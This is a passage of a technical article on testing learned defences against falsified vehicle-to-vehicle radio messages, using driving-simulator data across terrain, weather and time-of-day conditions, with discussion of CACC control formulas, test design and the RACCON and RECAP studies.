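# Testing safety defences for connected vehicles with simulated driving data across terrain, weather and time of day

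## Why defences for connected vehicles are tested in simulation first

A connected vehicle exchanges radio messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment and uses them in driving. The messages can warn it of hazards its own sensors cannot yet detect, such as hard braking beyond a bend. However, an attacker can send a false message that looks genuine, which may make a car speed up or follow too closely. Researchers have developed learned defences, which are software components trained on data that flag false or missing messages and may change how the vehicle responds. Testing these defences takes a great deal of driving data from many kinds of road, weather and light, some of it with attacks. Researchers have collected very little such data on real roads, so they generate it in simulation, which provides most of the evidence on how well these defences work.

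RACCON, a defence developed at the University of Florida, illustrates the whole procedure. It protects a single driving function, in which a car uses radio to help it follow the one ahead at a short distance. In *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, Boddupalli, Rao and Ray (2022) describe how they built and tested it in 24 simulated combinations of terrain, weather and time of day.

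### What the messages contain and what a signature proves

V2V refers to messages between vehicles, and V2X to messages between a vehicle and anything else. The most common kind is the status message, a regular broadcast that North American standards call the Basic Safety Message (BSM) and European ones the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). According to *VASP*, which presents a platform by Ansari, Petit and colleagues for simulating attacks on these messages, a BSM carries the sending vehicle's position, position accuracy, speed, heading, acceleration, rate of turn, steering-wheel angle, brake status, length and width. European vehicles can also broadcast hazard warnings and lists of objects that their sensors have detected.

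Receiving cars can act on this information directly. An emergency braking application checks whether an incoming message carries a hard-braking flag and whether the sender is ahead and close enough to matter. If so, it warns the driver.

Digital signatures protect the channel. The US Department of Transportation's factsheet *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024) describes a credential system that issues certificates to approved devices. A device uses these certificates to sign its messages and changes certificates regularly so that nobody can track the vehicle. The receiver ignores any message that lacks a valid certificate or whose certificate is on a list of revoked devices. The certificates follow IEEE 1609.2 in North America and ETSI TS 103 097 in Europe, according to ISO/TC 204's *ITS Cybersecurity Mechanisms and Building Blocks*.

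A valid signature shows that a message came from an approved device and was not altered on the way, but the message may still be false, because the sender can sign any numbers. This problem was the starting point for *VeReMi*, a public dataset of simulated attacks (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018), and it remains the reason for work on learned defences. An attacker needs valid credentials, but may own or steal them. Boddupalli and Ray point out in *REDEM*, a forerunner of RACCON, that cars are consumer goods, so an attacker can buy one and tamper with its radio.

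False messages between connected vehicles can cause crashes. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, describe a leading vehicle that reports a false speed or position, so the vehicle behind brakes too late. They also describe a vehicle nearing a junction whose false reports lead another driver or car to underestimate the risk of a side-on crash. Boddupalli and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a car accelerating at 0.5 m/s² keeps reporting a higher acceleration, in messages that fully comply with the protocol, until the car behind runs into it.

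Engineers therefore add misbehaviour detection, which checks the content of authenticated messages. Some false messages are easy to detect. If three successive messages put the same car in places it could not have travelled between in the time available, the receiver can discard them. When a device's misbehaviour crosses a set threshold, the credential system adds the device to the revocation list.

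Revocation protects other road users later, but it does little for a car already following the offender closely. Boddupalli and colleagues make this objection to earlier schemes, several of which combine the verdicts of many vehicles and evict the offender by majority vote. Such a vote isn't useful with only two vehicles, and even after an eviction the following car must still decide within a fraction of a second how hard to brake.

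### Following distance with and without the radio

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front using only the car's own sensors. Radar or lidar (a laser scanner) measures the gap and the leading vehicle's speed, and a controller uses these to set acceleration or braking. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses the leading vehicle's intended acceleration, which that vehicle sends by radio. Radar detects a speed change only after it has begun, but the radio message can arrive beforehand, so the following vehicle can drive closer.

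Engineers express the distance as a time headway, the time the following vehicle needs to reach the point where the leading vehicle is now. RACCON uses a controller from Amoozadeh, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *Platoon management with cooperative adaptive cruise control enabled by VANET*, a study of cars driving in tight columns. It sets the following vehicle's acceleration, a, by this formula:

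a = Ka · aL + Kv · (vL − v) + Kg · (g − v · T − G)

Here aL is the acceleration that the leading vehicle transmits, vL is its speed, v is the following vehicle's speed, g is the gap between them, T is the chosen time headway and G is the minimum gap. The constants Ka = 0.66, Kv = 0.99 per second and Kg = 4.08 per second squared determine how strongly the controller reacts to each term. For CACC, T is 0.55 s, and Boddupalli and colleagues set G to 1 m.

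Suppose both cars travel steadily at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The acceleration and speed terms are then zero, so the following car holds its speed only if the last bracket is also zero. This requires a gap of 25 × 0.55 + 1 = 14.75 m. With ACC's headway of 1.2 s, the same calculation gives 31 m. The real ACC gap is about 0.8 m larger, because its formula doesn't use the transmitted acceleration and instead assumes that the leading vehicle is braking as hard as it can. This correction uses the maximum braking of 5 m/s² in Amoozadeh and colleagues' table. The same table lists a minimum gap of 2 m for the CACC formula, and 1 m only for a separate emergency rule, so their settings would put the CACC car at 15.75 m.

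These short headways are realistic. Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2011), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, fitted a CACC system to two production cars and let 16 members of the public drive with it. The system offered time gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 s, against 1.1 to 2.2 s for ACC, and drivers chose gaps about half as long as they did with ACC. If cars are 5 m long, a steady line with gaps of 14.75 m instead of 31 m fits about 1.8 times as many vehicles into the same stretch of lane, and this gain is the reason to accept the radio's risks.

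Under this formula, if the leading vehicle overstates its acceleration by 1 m/s², the following vehicle immediately accelerates 0.66 m/s² harder than it should. Its radar still measures the true gap and speed, so the formula's other terms counteract the error as the gap shrinks. In theory, if the leading vehicle is holding a constant speed, the following vehicle settles only 0.16 m too close. A small, constant false value is therefore a weak attack against an ideal controller. The effect of a larger or changing one, timed to coincide with real braking, is harder to judge from the formula. It depends on how quickly the brakes respond (Amoozadeh and colleagues assume a lag of 0.4 s) and on what the leading vehicle does in the meantime, so it has to be tested on a track or in a computer simulation.

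Under the emergency rule, both ACC and CACC brake at full force if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a computed safe distance. When both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s and have equally good brakes, that distance is only 3.5 m.

### How RACCON detects a false message and responds

The simplest defence is to switch from cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) to ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) whenever something seems wrong. In Amoozadeh and colleagues' simulation, vehicles broadcast ten times a second, and the controller makes this switch after a single missed message. With ten cars driving at 20 m/s, the gap between cars grew from 16 m to 26 m after the radio failed. This defence works when messages stop but does nothing against false messages that arrive on time, and an attacker who can trigger it at will can take away the benefit of CACC.

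RACCON monitors the controller's output. At every step, the CACC formula calculates an acceleration from the latest message and sensor readings, and a predictor, a small neural network, estimates the normal acceleration for that situation. If the two differ by more than a preset alarm threshold, the system treats the message as anomalous. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and the best setting varies with the driving environment.

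Boddupalli and colleagues train the predictor only on attack-free driving, so that it models normal behaviour. They argue that a car needs a learned model because whether an acceleration is suspicious depends on context. The car could calculate the leading vehicle's acceleration from successive radar readings, but at 50 mph, 2 m/s² may be ordinary on a clear highway and suspicious in a city, and a fixed rule of motion cannot tell the two apart.

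That answer is reasonable, but the predictor takes the same inputs as the controller, which would include the suspect message. If it had learned the formula perfectly, it would respond to a false value just as the controller does, and the comparison would show no difference. Detection therefore depends on the predictor having learned only the combinations of speed, gap and acceleration that occur in driving without false messages, and making wrong estimates outside them. Experiments are needed to show how well this works, and the range of driving in the training data matters a great deal.

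After an alarm, or when messages stop, RACCON discards the transmitted acceleration, reads the sensors at their highest rate and calculates two candidate responses. The first uses the CACC formula, with the leading vehicle's acceleration calculated from the change in its measured speed, a method that was too crude for detection. The second comes from another learned model that uses only sensor readings. A plausibility checker computes the headway each candidate would leave in the worst case, such as the leading vehicle stopping abruptly. It accepts a candidate only if that headway lies between CACC's 0.55 s and ACC's 1.2 s, and it chooses the corrected formula when that gives the shorter headway. If neither candidate qualifies, the car falls back to ACC.

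This last check can override the learned components, and Boddupalli and colleagues base their safety claim on it. The claim holds only if the sensor readings are correct and nobody has tampered with RACCON itself, and they assume both. They justify the sensor assumption by arguing that attacking a radar requires different methods from attacking a radio link.

### The small data problem

Detectors are commonly trained on many examples of what they should catch, but almost no examples exist of attacks on vehicle messages. Boddupalli and colleagues call this the small data problem. Boddupalli and Ray add that time is unlikely to solve it, because attack data doesn't build up over the years as user data does for a recommendation system. Normal driving data is plentiful, so RACCON learns normal driving and measures departures from it. It can therefore also detect an attack without anyone having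 to describe that attack in advance.

Few cars are exposed to such attacks. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) calls China's programme the world's most ambitious, but puts the share of vehicles there with cellular V2X at around 4% in 2025. The trade publication Verdict reports that deployment in Europe and the United States consists largely of pilots and small testbeds.

Attack data is also scarce for the wired networks inside vehicles. The truck maker Scania generated its own attack data for these networks, and *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025) compares it with an open dataset of real recordings. In flooding attacks, 38.6% of the messages in the generated data were hostile, against 35.6% to 39.3% in the real data, which is a good match on one simple measure. The paper lists as a limitation that its method could not observe how the attacks affect a vehicle.

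Even a defence that learns from normal driving must be tested against attacks. Staging them on public roads would mean trying to cause collisions among people who have not agreed to take part. Van der Heijden and colleagues judge field studies of vehicle networks prohibitively expensive, especially for attacks meant to disrupt traffic or cause accidents, and find that mathematical models usually need large simplifications. Simulation is therefore the main method.

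Real data on normal driving is also limited for now. It will be plentiful once many cars with RACCON upload their records, as its designers envisage. But Boddupalli and colleagues found no repository with enough real driving across different conditions, and gave this as their reason for using simulated data. Simulation therefore has to supply both the attacks and the ordinary driving around them.

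Researchers use three kinds of simulated data. One kind comes from driving simulators, where a person in a car cab or seat with real controls drives through an artificial road scene, so the data include human reactions to conditions such as snow at night. RACCON's driving data came from such a simulator.

Traffic and network models run without a human driver. One program moves hundreds or thousands of vehicles through a road network while another works out which receivers each radio message reaches. Gaber and colleagues pair the traffic model SUMO with the network simulator ns-3 in this way, and *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tools to produce message logs from a simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt.

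To render a sensor scene, software draws the road, the other vehicles and the weather, then calculates what a camera or lidar would register. These scenes matter for a defence like RACCON because its fallback depends entirely on the car's own sensors. Gaber and colleagues describe two frameworks that simulate attacks on sensors as well as on messages, a situation that RACCON's designers assumed would not occur.

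## Choosing the terrain, weather and time-of-day conditions

A condition is one combination of terrain, weather and time of day, such as a snowy highway at night. Terrain here means the type of road and its surroundings, not hills. Boddupalli and colleagues combined three terrains (highway, suburban and urban) with four kinds of weather (clear, windy, rainy and snowy) and two times of day. They chose these factors because analysts of safety and congestion commonly use them to study human driving.

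Terrain, weather and time of day also affect a defence against false messages by changing how the leading vehicle moves, how hard the following vehicle can brake and how many radio messages arrive. Some of these effects are large and others are close to zero.

### Speed and headway in bad weather

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has gathered measurements of how traffic responds to weather, most of them from motorways. FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* gives these ranges for freeways, where capacity means the largest number of vehicles that can pass a point in an hour:

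| Weather | Loss of average speed | Loss of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Light rain or snow | 3–13% | 4–11% |
| Heavy rain | 3–16% | 10–30% |
| Heavy snow | 5–40% | 12–27% |
| Low visibility | 10–12% | 12% |

The ranges are wide because they pool studies that come from different regions and define "heavy" differently. An older review, FHWA's *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather*, reports the studies one by one. Near Toronto, Ibrahim and Hall (1994) found that light snow reduced motorway speeds in light traffic by about 1 km/h, while heavy snow reduced them by 37 to 42 km/h. On main roads with traffic lights, FHWA estimates that speeds fall by 10 to 25% on a wet surface and 30 to 40% on snow or slush, so rain slows traffic more there than on a motorway.

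Drivers also leave more room in heavy rain. A study of two Virginia motorways, reviewed by FHWA, found that heavy rain cut capacity by 25 to 30% but speed by only 3 to 5%. If a lane's capacity falls from 2,000 vehicles an hour to 1,500, the average time between vehicles rises from 1.8 s to 2.4 s, which at nearly the same speed means much more distance between them. A leading vehicle with more room ahead can brake more gently, so its pattern of acceleration may change even when its speed hardly does.

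That last step is an inference, because direct evidence on acceleration in bad weather is thin. When FHWA compiled its review, video methods could not track individual vehicles in rain, snow or low visibility, so researchers had to infer driver behaviour from total flows. Sterzin (2004) adjusted a traffic model until it matched measured traffic, and had to make the simulated drivers accelerate and brake less sharply in rain or snow. Their desired speeds also varied more. But according to FHWA's newer summary, speed variance can fall by 25% in rain, so a designer cannot tell from these two findings how much drivers vary in the wet.

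In Idaho, Kyte and colleagues (2001) found that drivers' speed stayed nearly constant until visibility fell below about a kilometre. Below about 280 m, speed dropped steeply, by 0.77 km/h for every further 10 m of visibility lost. At a visibility of 100 m, drivers would therefore go about 14 km/h slower than their normal speed of 122 km/h.

### Tyre grip

A car's maximum braking deceleration is roughly the friction coefficient between tyre and road multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². RACCON's controller assumes a maximum of 5 m/s², which requires a coefficient of at least 0.51. A dry road easily exceeds this. If the coefficient on packed snow is 0.2, no car can brake harder than about 2 m/s² there.

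Less grip does not automatically mean that the following vehicle needs more distance. In RACCON's emergency rule, the safe distance for two vehicles at the same speed v is

S = 0.1 · v + v²/(2 · DF) − v²/(2 · DL) + 1

where DF and DL are the maximum braking of the following and leading vehicles. If snow reduces both equally, the two middle terms still cancel. The trouble starts when the vehicles differ, for instance because only the leading one has winter tyres. Take 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a following vehicle that brakes 20% less well. On a dry road, at 4 and 5 m/s², the safe distance is 8.1 m, which is inside the 9.25 m gap that CACC keeps at that speed. Halve the grip of both vehicles and it becomes 13.75 m. The same cars at the same speed are now too close, and a false message that delays braking has less margin to use up before a crash.

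For RACCON, Boddupalli and colleagues recorded the leading vehicle's motion from the simulator and calculated the following vehicle's response with the CACC formula, for which they list one set of constants. Snow therefore affects the data mainly through how a person drove the leading vehicle.

### Two meanings of "time of day"

At night it is dark and there are often fewer cars on the road. A test design should treat these as separate effects.

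Darkness changes how people drive, even on a dry road. FHWA reports capacity measurements by Brilon and Ponzlet (1995) at 15 German motorway sites. On six-lane motorways on weekdays, darkness reduced capacity by 13% on a dry road, and a wet road reduced it by 12% in daylight. Darkness and a wet road together reduced it by 38%, well above the 25% that adding the two would suggest. Testing a defence only on wet roads by day and dry roads by night would therefore miss the combination that reduced capacity most.

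Traffic volume follows the working day and also changes with the weather. In 64 winter storms on Iowa interstates, volumes fell by an average of 29%. Winter rush hours often happen in the dark, while roads are empty at five on a summer morning, when it is already light. A driving simulator has separate settings for light and traffic. If the designer changes both at once, nobody can tell later which one caused a difference in the results.

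Chen (1995), a study in FHWA's review, found that light and weather influence drivers mainly in congested traffic and hardly at all in free-flowing traffic. If that holds generally, a night drive on an empty road is weak evidence about how people drive at night in a queue. Boddupalli and colleagues added surrounding traffic to make the recorded driving realistic, but they did not include traffic density among their factors.

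### Radio reception

For current vehicle radio, which works at about 5.9 GHz, terrain matters far more than weather. *Empirical Study of DSRC Performance Based on Safety Pilot Model Deployment Data* (2016) analysed messages between 1,050 vehicles and roadside units in Michigan. Buildings and other vehicles blocking the path had the greatest influence on range and message delivery, and weather had little. *Exploring the Practical Limits of Cooperative Awareness in Vehicular Communications* (2015) describes road tests in Sweden, the Netherlands, Italy and Finland that also found considerably worse delivery in suburban and urban surroundings. *Observations of 5.9 GHz radio propagation and 802.11p network performance* (Clayton, Stocker and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements at three road junctions, where the greatest distance at which more than 90% of messages still arrived was 45 to 70 m,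 depending on the junction.

Rain begins to matter at much higher frequencies, where the wavelength is closer to the size of a raindrop. The International Telecommunication Union's standard formula gives the loss as k · R^α decibels per kilometre, where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and k and α depend on the frequency. For rain of 50 mm/h, the loss is about 0.4 dB per kilometre at 6 GHz and about 17 dB at 60 GHz. At 60 GHz, this rain removes roughly 70% of the signal's power over 300 m but only about 6% over a 15 m following gap, leaving aside spray and water on the antenna. Rain at 60 GHz is therefore a problem for distant warnings and much less so for close following. In *mmWave on the Road*, Dimce, Amjad and Dressler added standard rain and snow losses of this kind to the network simulator ns-3, so a designer can use them instead of inventing numbers.

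Lost messages can look like jamming and set off RACCON's fallback. A test in which every honest message arrives will understate how often this happens among tall buildings.

### What a change of condition does to a learned defence

A normal-behaviour model trained only on highways, where accelerating at 2 m/s² at 50 mph is ordinary, would miss an attacker who reports the same values in a city, where they may be abnormal. A model trained only in a city would raise a false alarm when an honest driver accelerates to join highway traffic. Similarly, when snow limits any car to about 2 m/s², a report of 2 m/s² should be suspicious, but a model trained only on dry roads would treat it as normal.

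Training on all conditions together, as Boddupalli and colleagues did, solves part of the problem, but the predictor still has no input for terrain, weather or time of day. Speed and gap may distinguish a city street from a highway, but a car travelling at 50 mph can produce nearly the same inputs on a snowy highway as on a clear one. The defence therefore tends to treat behaviour that is normal in one condition as acceptable in all of them.

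RACCON adjusts its alarm threshold for driving conditions using maps, the current weather and the time of day. An attacker who can falsify the weather data could therefore push the defence towards a more tolerant threshold. *Weather Data Spoofing Attacks on Rain-Adaptive Millimeter-Wave Frequency Selection* (2026) considers a related attack on vehicle radios that choose their frequency according to the rain.

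### From 24 conditions to 216, and back to 12

Three terrains, four kinds of weather and two times of day give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 conditions. At about 15 minutes each, RACCON's recordings total six hours, which is manageable. But each added factor multiplies the number of conditions. Adding three traffic densities and three driving styles would give 24 × 3 × 3 = 216 conditions and 54 hours of driving, even with only one driver per condition.

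Pairwise coverage needs fewer runs than testing every combination. The designer makes sure that every pair of levels, such as snow with night or urban with rain, occurs in at least one run. The three original factors give 12 pairs of terrain and weather, 8 of weather and time, and 6 of terrain and time. Each run contains only one pair of terrain and weather, so at least 12 runs are necessary. Twelve are enough if day and night alternate across the weather-by-terrain grid like the squares of a chessboard, because every row and column then contains both.

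The same 12 runs can carry the two extra factors as well. In the table below, each cell is one run, giving the time of day, the traffic density and the driving style:

| | Highway | Suburban | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | day, light, cautious | night, medium, average | day, heavy, aggressive |
| Windy | night, medium, aggressive | day, heavy, cautious | night, light, average |
| Rain | day, heavy, average | night, light, aggressive | day, medium, cautious |
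| Snow | night, light, cautious | day, medium, average | night, heavy, aggressive |

All 89 possible pairs among the five factors appear somewhere in this table. Three hours of driving replace 54.

These runs can miss effects that depend on three factors together. The table includes snow on the highway only at night, in light traffic, with a cautious driver, so the runs would not reveal a defence that fails on snowy highways by day. If a defence fails in the one snowy-highway run, further runs are needed to tell whether snow, darkness or the driver was responsible.

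How serious this is depends on how large three-way effects are. The German capacity figures allow a rough check, with motorway width as the third factor. On six-lane roads, darkness and wet together reduced capacity by 13 percentage points more than the sum of their separate reductions. On four-lane roads, the separate reductions were 19% and 18% and the joint reduction was 47%, an excess of 10 points. The interaction between darkness and wet is large, but road width changes it by only about 3 points, so a pairwise design would have caught most of the effect here. However, this is one comparison between two kinds of motorway, and it measures drivers rather than a defence.

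Pairwise coverage suits testing better than training, because a model learns normal driving from examples, and 12 runs give it none from half of the original 24 conditions. A sensible approach is to train on the full grid and use pairwise runs only for the added factors or for repeating the tests each time the software changes.

### Taking the factors from the intended use

Terrain, weather and time of day are a conventional choice of test conditions, and a designer should check them against the conditions in which the defence will have to work. Engineers of automated vehicles call the conditions under which a system is designed to function its operational design domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), numbered ISO 34503, gives a common way to describe these conditions. It distinguishes this domain from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will drive, which may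 include some that the designers left out. The standard requires developers to check how much of the design domain their test scenarios cover. It also calls for tests outside the domain, since people will take the vehicle there.

ISO 34503 sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery covers things that don't move, including road type, bends and slopes, lane markings, surface condition, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles such as fog and dust, lighting, and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself. RACCON's three factors relate to four or five of these items, and the rest are fixed or unstated.

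The standard applies mainly to vehicles that do all the driving within their limits. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a free British specification with a very similar structure, may also suit systems that do only part of the driving, such as cruise control. It adds that drivers should not be able to switch these systems on outside their intended conditions.

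BSI also defines levels numerically, so a label such as "rain" can be turned into a test setting. Light rain is below 2.5 mm/h, moderate rain is up to 7.6 mm/h and heavy rain is up to 50 mm/h. Snow is light if visibility stays above 1 km and heavy if it falls below 500 m. Day means more than 2,000 lux, night means less than 1 lux, and anything in between is low light. Labels without numbers cause confusion. For example, rain of 5 mm/h is moderate on this scale but was "light" in the Virginia study. A city street under lamps is usually brighter than 1 lux, so an "urban night" in a simulator often counts as low light by BSI's definition, while an unlit highway counts as night.

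Testers can derive test levels from a vehicle's intended use. In one of BSI's examples, an off-road trial of automated vehicles at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, the organisers allowed rain up to 10 mm/h, wind up to 15 m/s and light or moderate snow, and excluded ice. A tester could run tests with rain at 0, 2.5, 7.6 and 10 mm/h, plus one at perhaps 15 mm/h to see what happens beyond the limit. Ice also needs at least one run, because the vehicle must respond safely when it meets a surface it was not meant to use.

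### Equal time or real exposure

RACCON's 24 drives are equally long, so night, snow and wind are heavily over-represented compared with ordinary driving. Clear daytime driving takes up 45 minutes of the six hours. Half of RACCON's data is night driving, whereas Varghese and Shankar, in *Passenger Vehicle Occupant Fatalities by Day and Night*, put the share of American travel in darkness at about 25%.

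Equal time is still the better choice for finding weaknesses. If snow makes up 2% of travel somewhere, six hours of simulated driving divided in proportion to exposure would include about seven minutes of snow. Spread over six snow conditions, that leaves little more than a minute each, which is too little to estimate an error rate.

An average that gives every condition equal time is the wrong basis for predicting how the defence will perform on the road, so the results need to be weighted afterwards. The overall rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's share of real driving multiplied by its error rate. If false alarms affect 1% of messages by day and 4% at night, the equal-time average is 2.5%, but with 25% of travel in darkness the weighted rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% = 1.75%. The National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) charts American vehicle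 miles by hour of the day from the 2009 and 2017 national travel surveys, which would supply weights for both time of day and traffic volume.

Test conditions can also reasonably be weighted by crash risk instead of exposure. Varghese and Shankar also report that 49% of deaths among vehicle occupants occur at night. Since only 25% of travel happens then, a mile at night is nearly three times as deadly as a mile in daylight, and a designer concerned with crashes could justify giving night half of the test. In training, the weights change the model itself, because a predictor trained on equal shares of each condition gives a windy suburban night as much weight as a clear highway in the afternoon.

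### What a simple grid leaves out

RACCON's four weather conditions include wind but not fog. In FHWA's figures for 2019 to 2023, low visibility accounts for 4% of weather-related crashes in the United States and 13% of the deaths, compared with 1% and 2% for severe crosswinds. Wind does affect driving, and drivers in the Idaho study slowed by about 12 km/h when wind speeds exceeded 24 km/h. But if the four conditions had been chosen by danger, fog would probably have been among them.

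A single "snow" level can cover conditions that reduce speed by anywhere from 1 km/h to 40 km/h. If the simulated snow was light, heavy snow is in effect a new condition for the model. This problem shows up when the defence scores well on simulated snow but raises many alarms in the first real storm.

A drive that keeps one condition from start to finish contains no transitions. Dusk lasts longer than a 15-minute drive, and BSI notes that rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. A car may therefore pass in and out of rain several times in one journey, with RACCON changing its threshold each time. Errors would cluster around each change. An average for each condition would hide them, so a tester has to plot alarms against time.

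Icy driving conditions depend more on the road surface than on the current weather. A 1977 FHWA study found that speeds fell by 13% on a wet road while snow was falling and by 42% on packed snow. A road can stay icy for days under a clear sky. If the test grid lists only weather, failures on such a road appear in the clear-weather results, where they are hard to explain.

Hills can make genuine messages look false, because the messages carry the intended acceleration. On a 5% climb, gravity reduces acceleration by 9.81 × 0.05 = 0.49 m/s², unless the vehicle's controller compensates. A driver who requests 0.5 m/s² then hardly speeds up, and the car behind receives a message that overstates the true acceleration, just as an attacker's would. On a sharp bend, a radar that points straight ahead can lose the leading vehicle or pick up one in the next lane, and RACCON's fallback needs that radar.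 Both problems would cause alarms that recur at the same places on the map.

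## Recording human drivers in a driving simulator

Boddupalli and colleagues collected RACCON's driving data in a driving simulator rather than with purely software tools such as Matlab, because realistic driving environments are hard to program.

*RECAP* (Boddupalli, Lin and Ray, 2024), a later paper from the same group, gives more detail about the drivers. It presents a successor to RACCON that also protects against false sensor readings. The simulator, conditions, recording length and sampling rate are the same in both papers, so the recordings probably are too.

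### The recording procedure

The simulator was a Realtime Technologies RDS1000. According to the company's *2021 RDS-1000 PS*, the driver sits in a quarter of a car's cab, with real pedals, a steering wheel that resists the driver's hands, and three 65-inch screens that give a 205-degree view. Loudspeakers play engine, tyre and wind noise. The simulator comes with scenarios that have preset lighting, visibility and road grip to resemble real conditions.

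The simulator can also drive itself, as Boddupalli, Chamarthi and colleagues point out in *CAVELIER*, so a dataset's description has to state who or what was driving. University students drove for RECAP. The researchers told them to drive by hand, as they naturally would in each environment and its traffic, and to obey traffic rules and speed limits.

The simulator recorded the car's motion 100 times a second, so a drive of about 15 minutes gave 90,000 samples. All 24 conditions together gave 2.16 million.

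The sample count makes the dataset look richer than it is, because neighbouring samples are nearly identical. A car braking at 2 m/s² changes its speed by only 0.02 m/s between samples. The number of separate braking and accelerating episodes would better indicate how much a model can learn, but neither paper reports it. The high rate is still useful because RECAP's controller also runs at 100 steps a second and can use the recordings directly. Anyone who needs fewer samples can drop some.

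### A following vehicle that exists only in software

The student drives the leading vehicle, and no second car follows it in the simulator. Software reads the recorded path afterwards and works out how a car with CACC would have followed. RECAP's version goes through these steps for every sample:

1. Read the leading vehicle's position, speed and acceleration.
2. Put them into the CACC formula, which gives the following vehicle's desired acceleration.
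3. Move the following vehicle's actual acceleration part of the way towards the desired one, because an engine and brakes need time to respond.
4. Update the following vehicle's speed and position, then go on to the next sample, 0.01 s later.

In step 3, the new acceleration is the old one plus (desired − old) × 0.01/τ, where τ is the response lag in seconds. Amoozadeh and colleagues assume a lag of 0.4 s, so each step closes one fortieth of the difference. After 0.4 s, the car has reached about 64% of the desired acceleration.

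Researchers can use one recorded drive in many tests, because software can replay the same path with and without an attack, and with RACCON, plain CACC or a switch to ACC. Any difference in the outcome then comes from the attack or the defence, rather than from the small changes a person makes each time they drive a route. The students who drive also don't have to experience staged collisions.

The drawback is that snow can change only how the leading vehicle moves, through the student's caution and the scenario's grip setting. Neither paper describes any adjustment to the calculated vehicle behind it. (RECAP's own tests use only the clear daytime highway, so the problem doesn't arise there.)

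The formula's gap term can produce unrealistic braking. If the following car is half a metre too close and everything else is steady, the formula sets its braking at 0.5 × 4.08 = 2.04 m/s², which is already the limit on packed snow. If the car is a metre too close, the formula sets twice that, and the calculated car brakes that hard after the usual lag, whereas a real car would slide and end up even closer.

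RACCON's predictor learns to estimate the formula's output, which is the same on any road for given inputs. A slide therefore leaves the relationship between inputs and output intact, but it takes the car to combinations of speed and gap that the calculated vehicle never reached, where nobody has tested the predictor's estimates.

The calculated car also has perfect sensors, and RECAP relies on this more than RACCON does. One of its checks compares the leading vehicle's reported acceleration with the acceleration that two successive positions imply:

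a = 2 · (Δx − v · Δt) / Δt²

Here Δx is the distance the leading vehicle moved between two readings, v is its speed at the first reading and Δt is the time between them. When Δt is 0.01 s, the formula multiplies any error in Δx by 20,000, so an error of one millimetre changes the result by 20 m/s², four times the hardest braking the controller assumes. Boddupalli and colleagues mention no sensor noise in their data. With a real radar, the check would need heavy smoothing or a longer interval between readings, and noise-free recordings don't show how much of either would be enough.

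The calculated car's radio is also better than a real one. In RECAP's model it receives a new value at every step, a hundred times a second, while the vehicles in Amoozadeh and colleagues' simulation broadcast ten times a second. If a driver's braking increases by 5 m/s² every second, a message that is 0.1 s old is wrong by 0.5 m/s², even though the sender is honest. The data used to train a defence here contain no errors of that kind.

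Neither paper specifies which recorded signal represents the radio message. CACC is supposed to transmit the intended acceleration, which the pedal positions indicate slightly before the car responds. If the data use the car's measured acceleration instead, they lack the advance warning that justifies CACC's short headway.

The surrounding traffic influenced the student but could not react to the calculated vehicle, which was not in the scene. No other car could cut into the gap ahead of it. The student also never saw a car 0.55 s behind, and seeing one might make a real driver brake more gently or change lanes. The papers don't explain how the calculated vehicle behaved when the student changed lanes.

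### How many drivers, and in what order

Neither paper gives the number of students who drove. If one student drove all 24 conditions, the model learned only that person's habits. If a different student drove each condition, any difference between snow and clear weather is mixed with the difference between two drivers.

Suppose drivers' average speeds on the same road have a standard deviation of 8 km/h. The difference between two randomly chosen drivers then has a standard deviation of 8 × √2 ≈ 11 km/h. Heavy rain typically reduces motorway speeds by 3 to 16%, or 3 to 16 km/h at 100 km/h, so with one driver per condition, the effect of rain could not be distinguished from the difference between drivers. With 30 drivers per condition, the standard error of each average falls to 8/√30 ≈ 1.5 km/h.

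In *Exploratory Analysis of Young Drivers' Speed and Vehicle Lateral Positioning*, Gkyrtis, Botzoris and Kokkalis (2026) had 30 young Greek drivers, all civil engineering students, each drive a rural road and a highway, by day and by night, for three minutes at a time. This took six hours in total (30 × 4 × 3 = 360 minutes), the same as RACCON's recordings, but covered four conditions with 30 drivers in each, compared with RACCON's 24 conditions.

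A design between the two could have each student drive four conditions for 15 minutes each. Six students would cover the whole grid once, and 24 students would cover it four times in 24 hours of driving. Each condition would then have data from four drivers, and each student would spend only an hour in the simulator.

Recruiting only students also has a drawback. Nearly half of the Greek sample had less than three years of driving experience, and they used highways less than any other type of road. Close following is most useful on highways, so students have the least practice on the terrain that matters most to CACC. They are easy to recruit on a campus, which probably explains why both groups used them.

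The order of the conditions matters because drivers get used to the simulator and get tired. If everyone starts with a clear highway by day and finishes with a snowy city at night, practice and fatigue will affect how they drive in the last condition, regardless of the snow. The usual remedy is to give each driver a different order, so that every condition comes early for some drivers and late for others.

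Practice drives help for the same reason. Gkyrtis and colleagues let each person drive freely for five to six minutes before recording, and discarded the first minute of every recorded drive. Neither RACCON's nor RECAP's description mentions practice. One minute of a RACCON drive is 6,000 samples, a fifteenth of the data for that condition. If that minute contains clumsy first attempts at braking, a model of normal behaviour trained on it learns them as normal.

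Researchers also have to keep each driver's recordings together when they divide the data into training and test sets. Boddupalli and colleagues pooled RACCON's recordings from all conditions and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the same student appears in both sets, the test measures how well the defence works behind a driver it was trained on, which is of little use to a buyer.

### What "typical" driving leaves out

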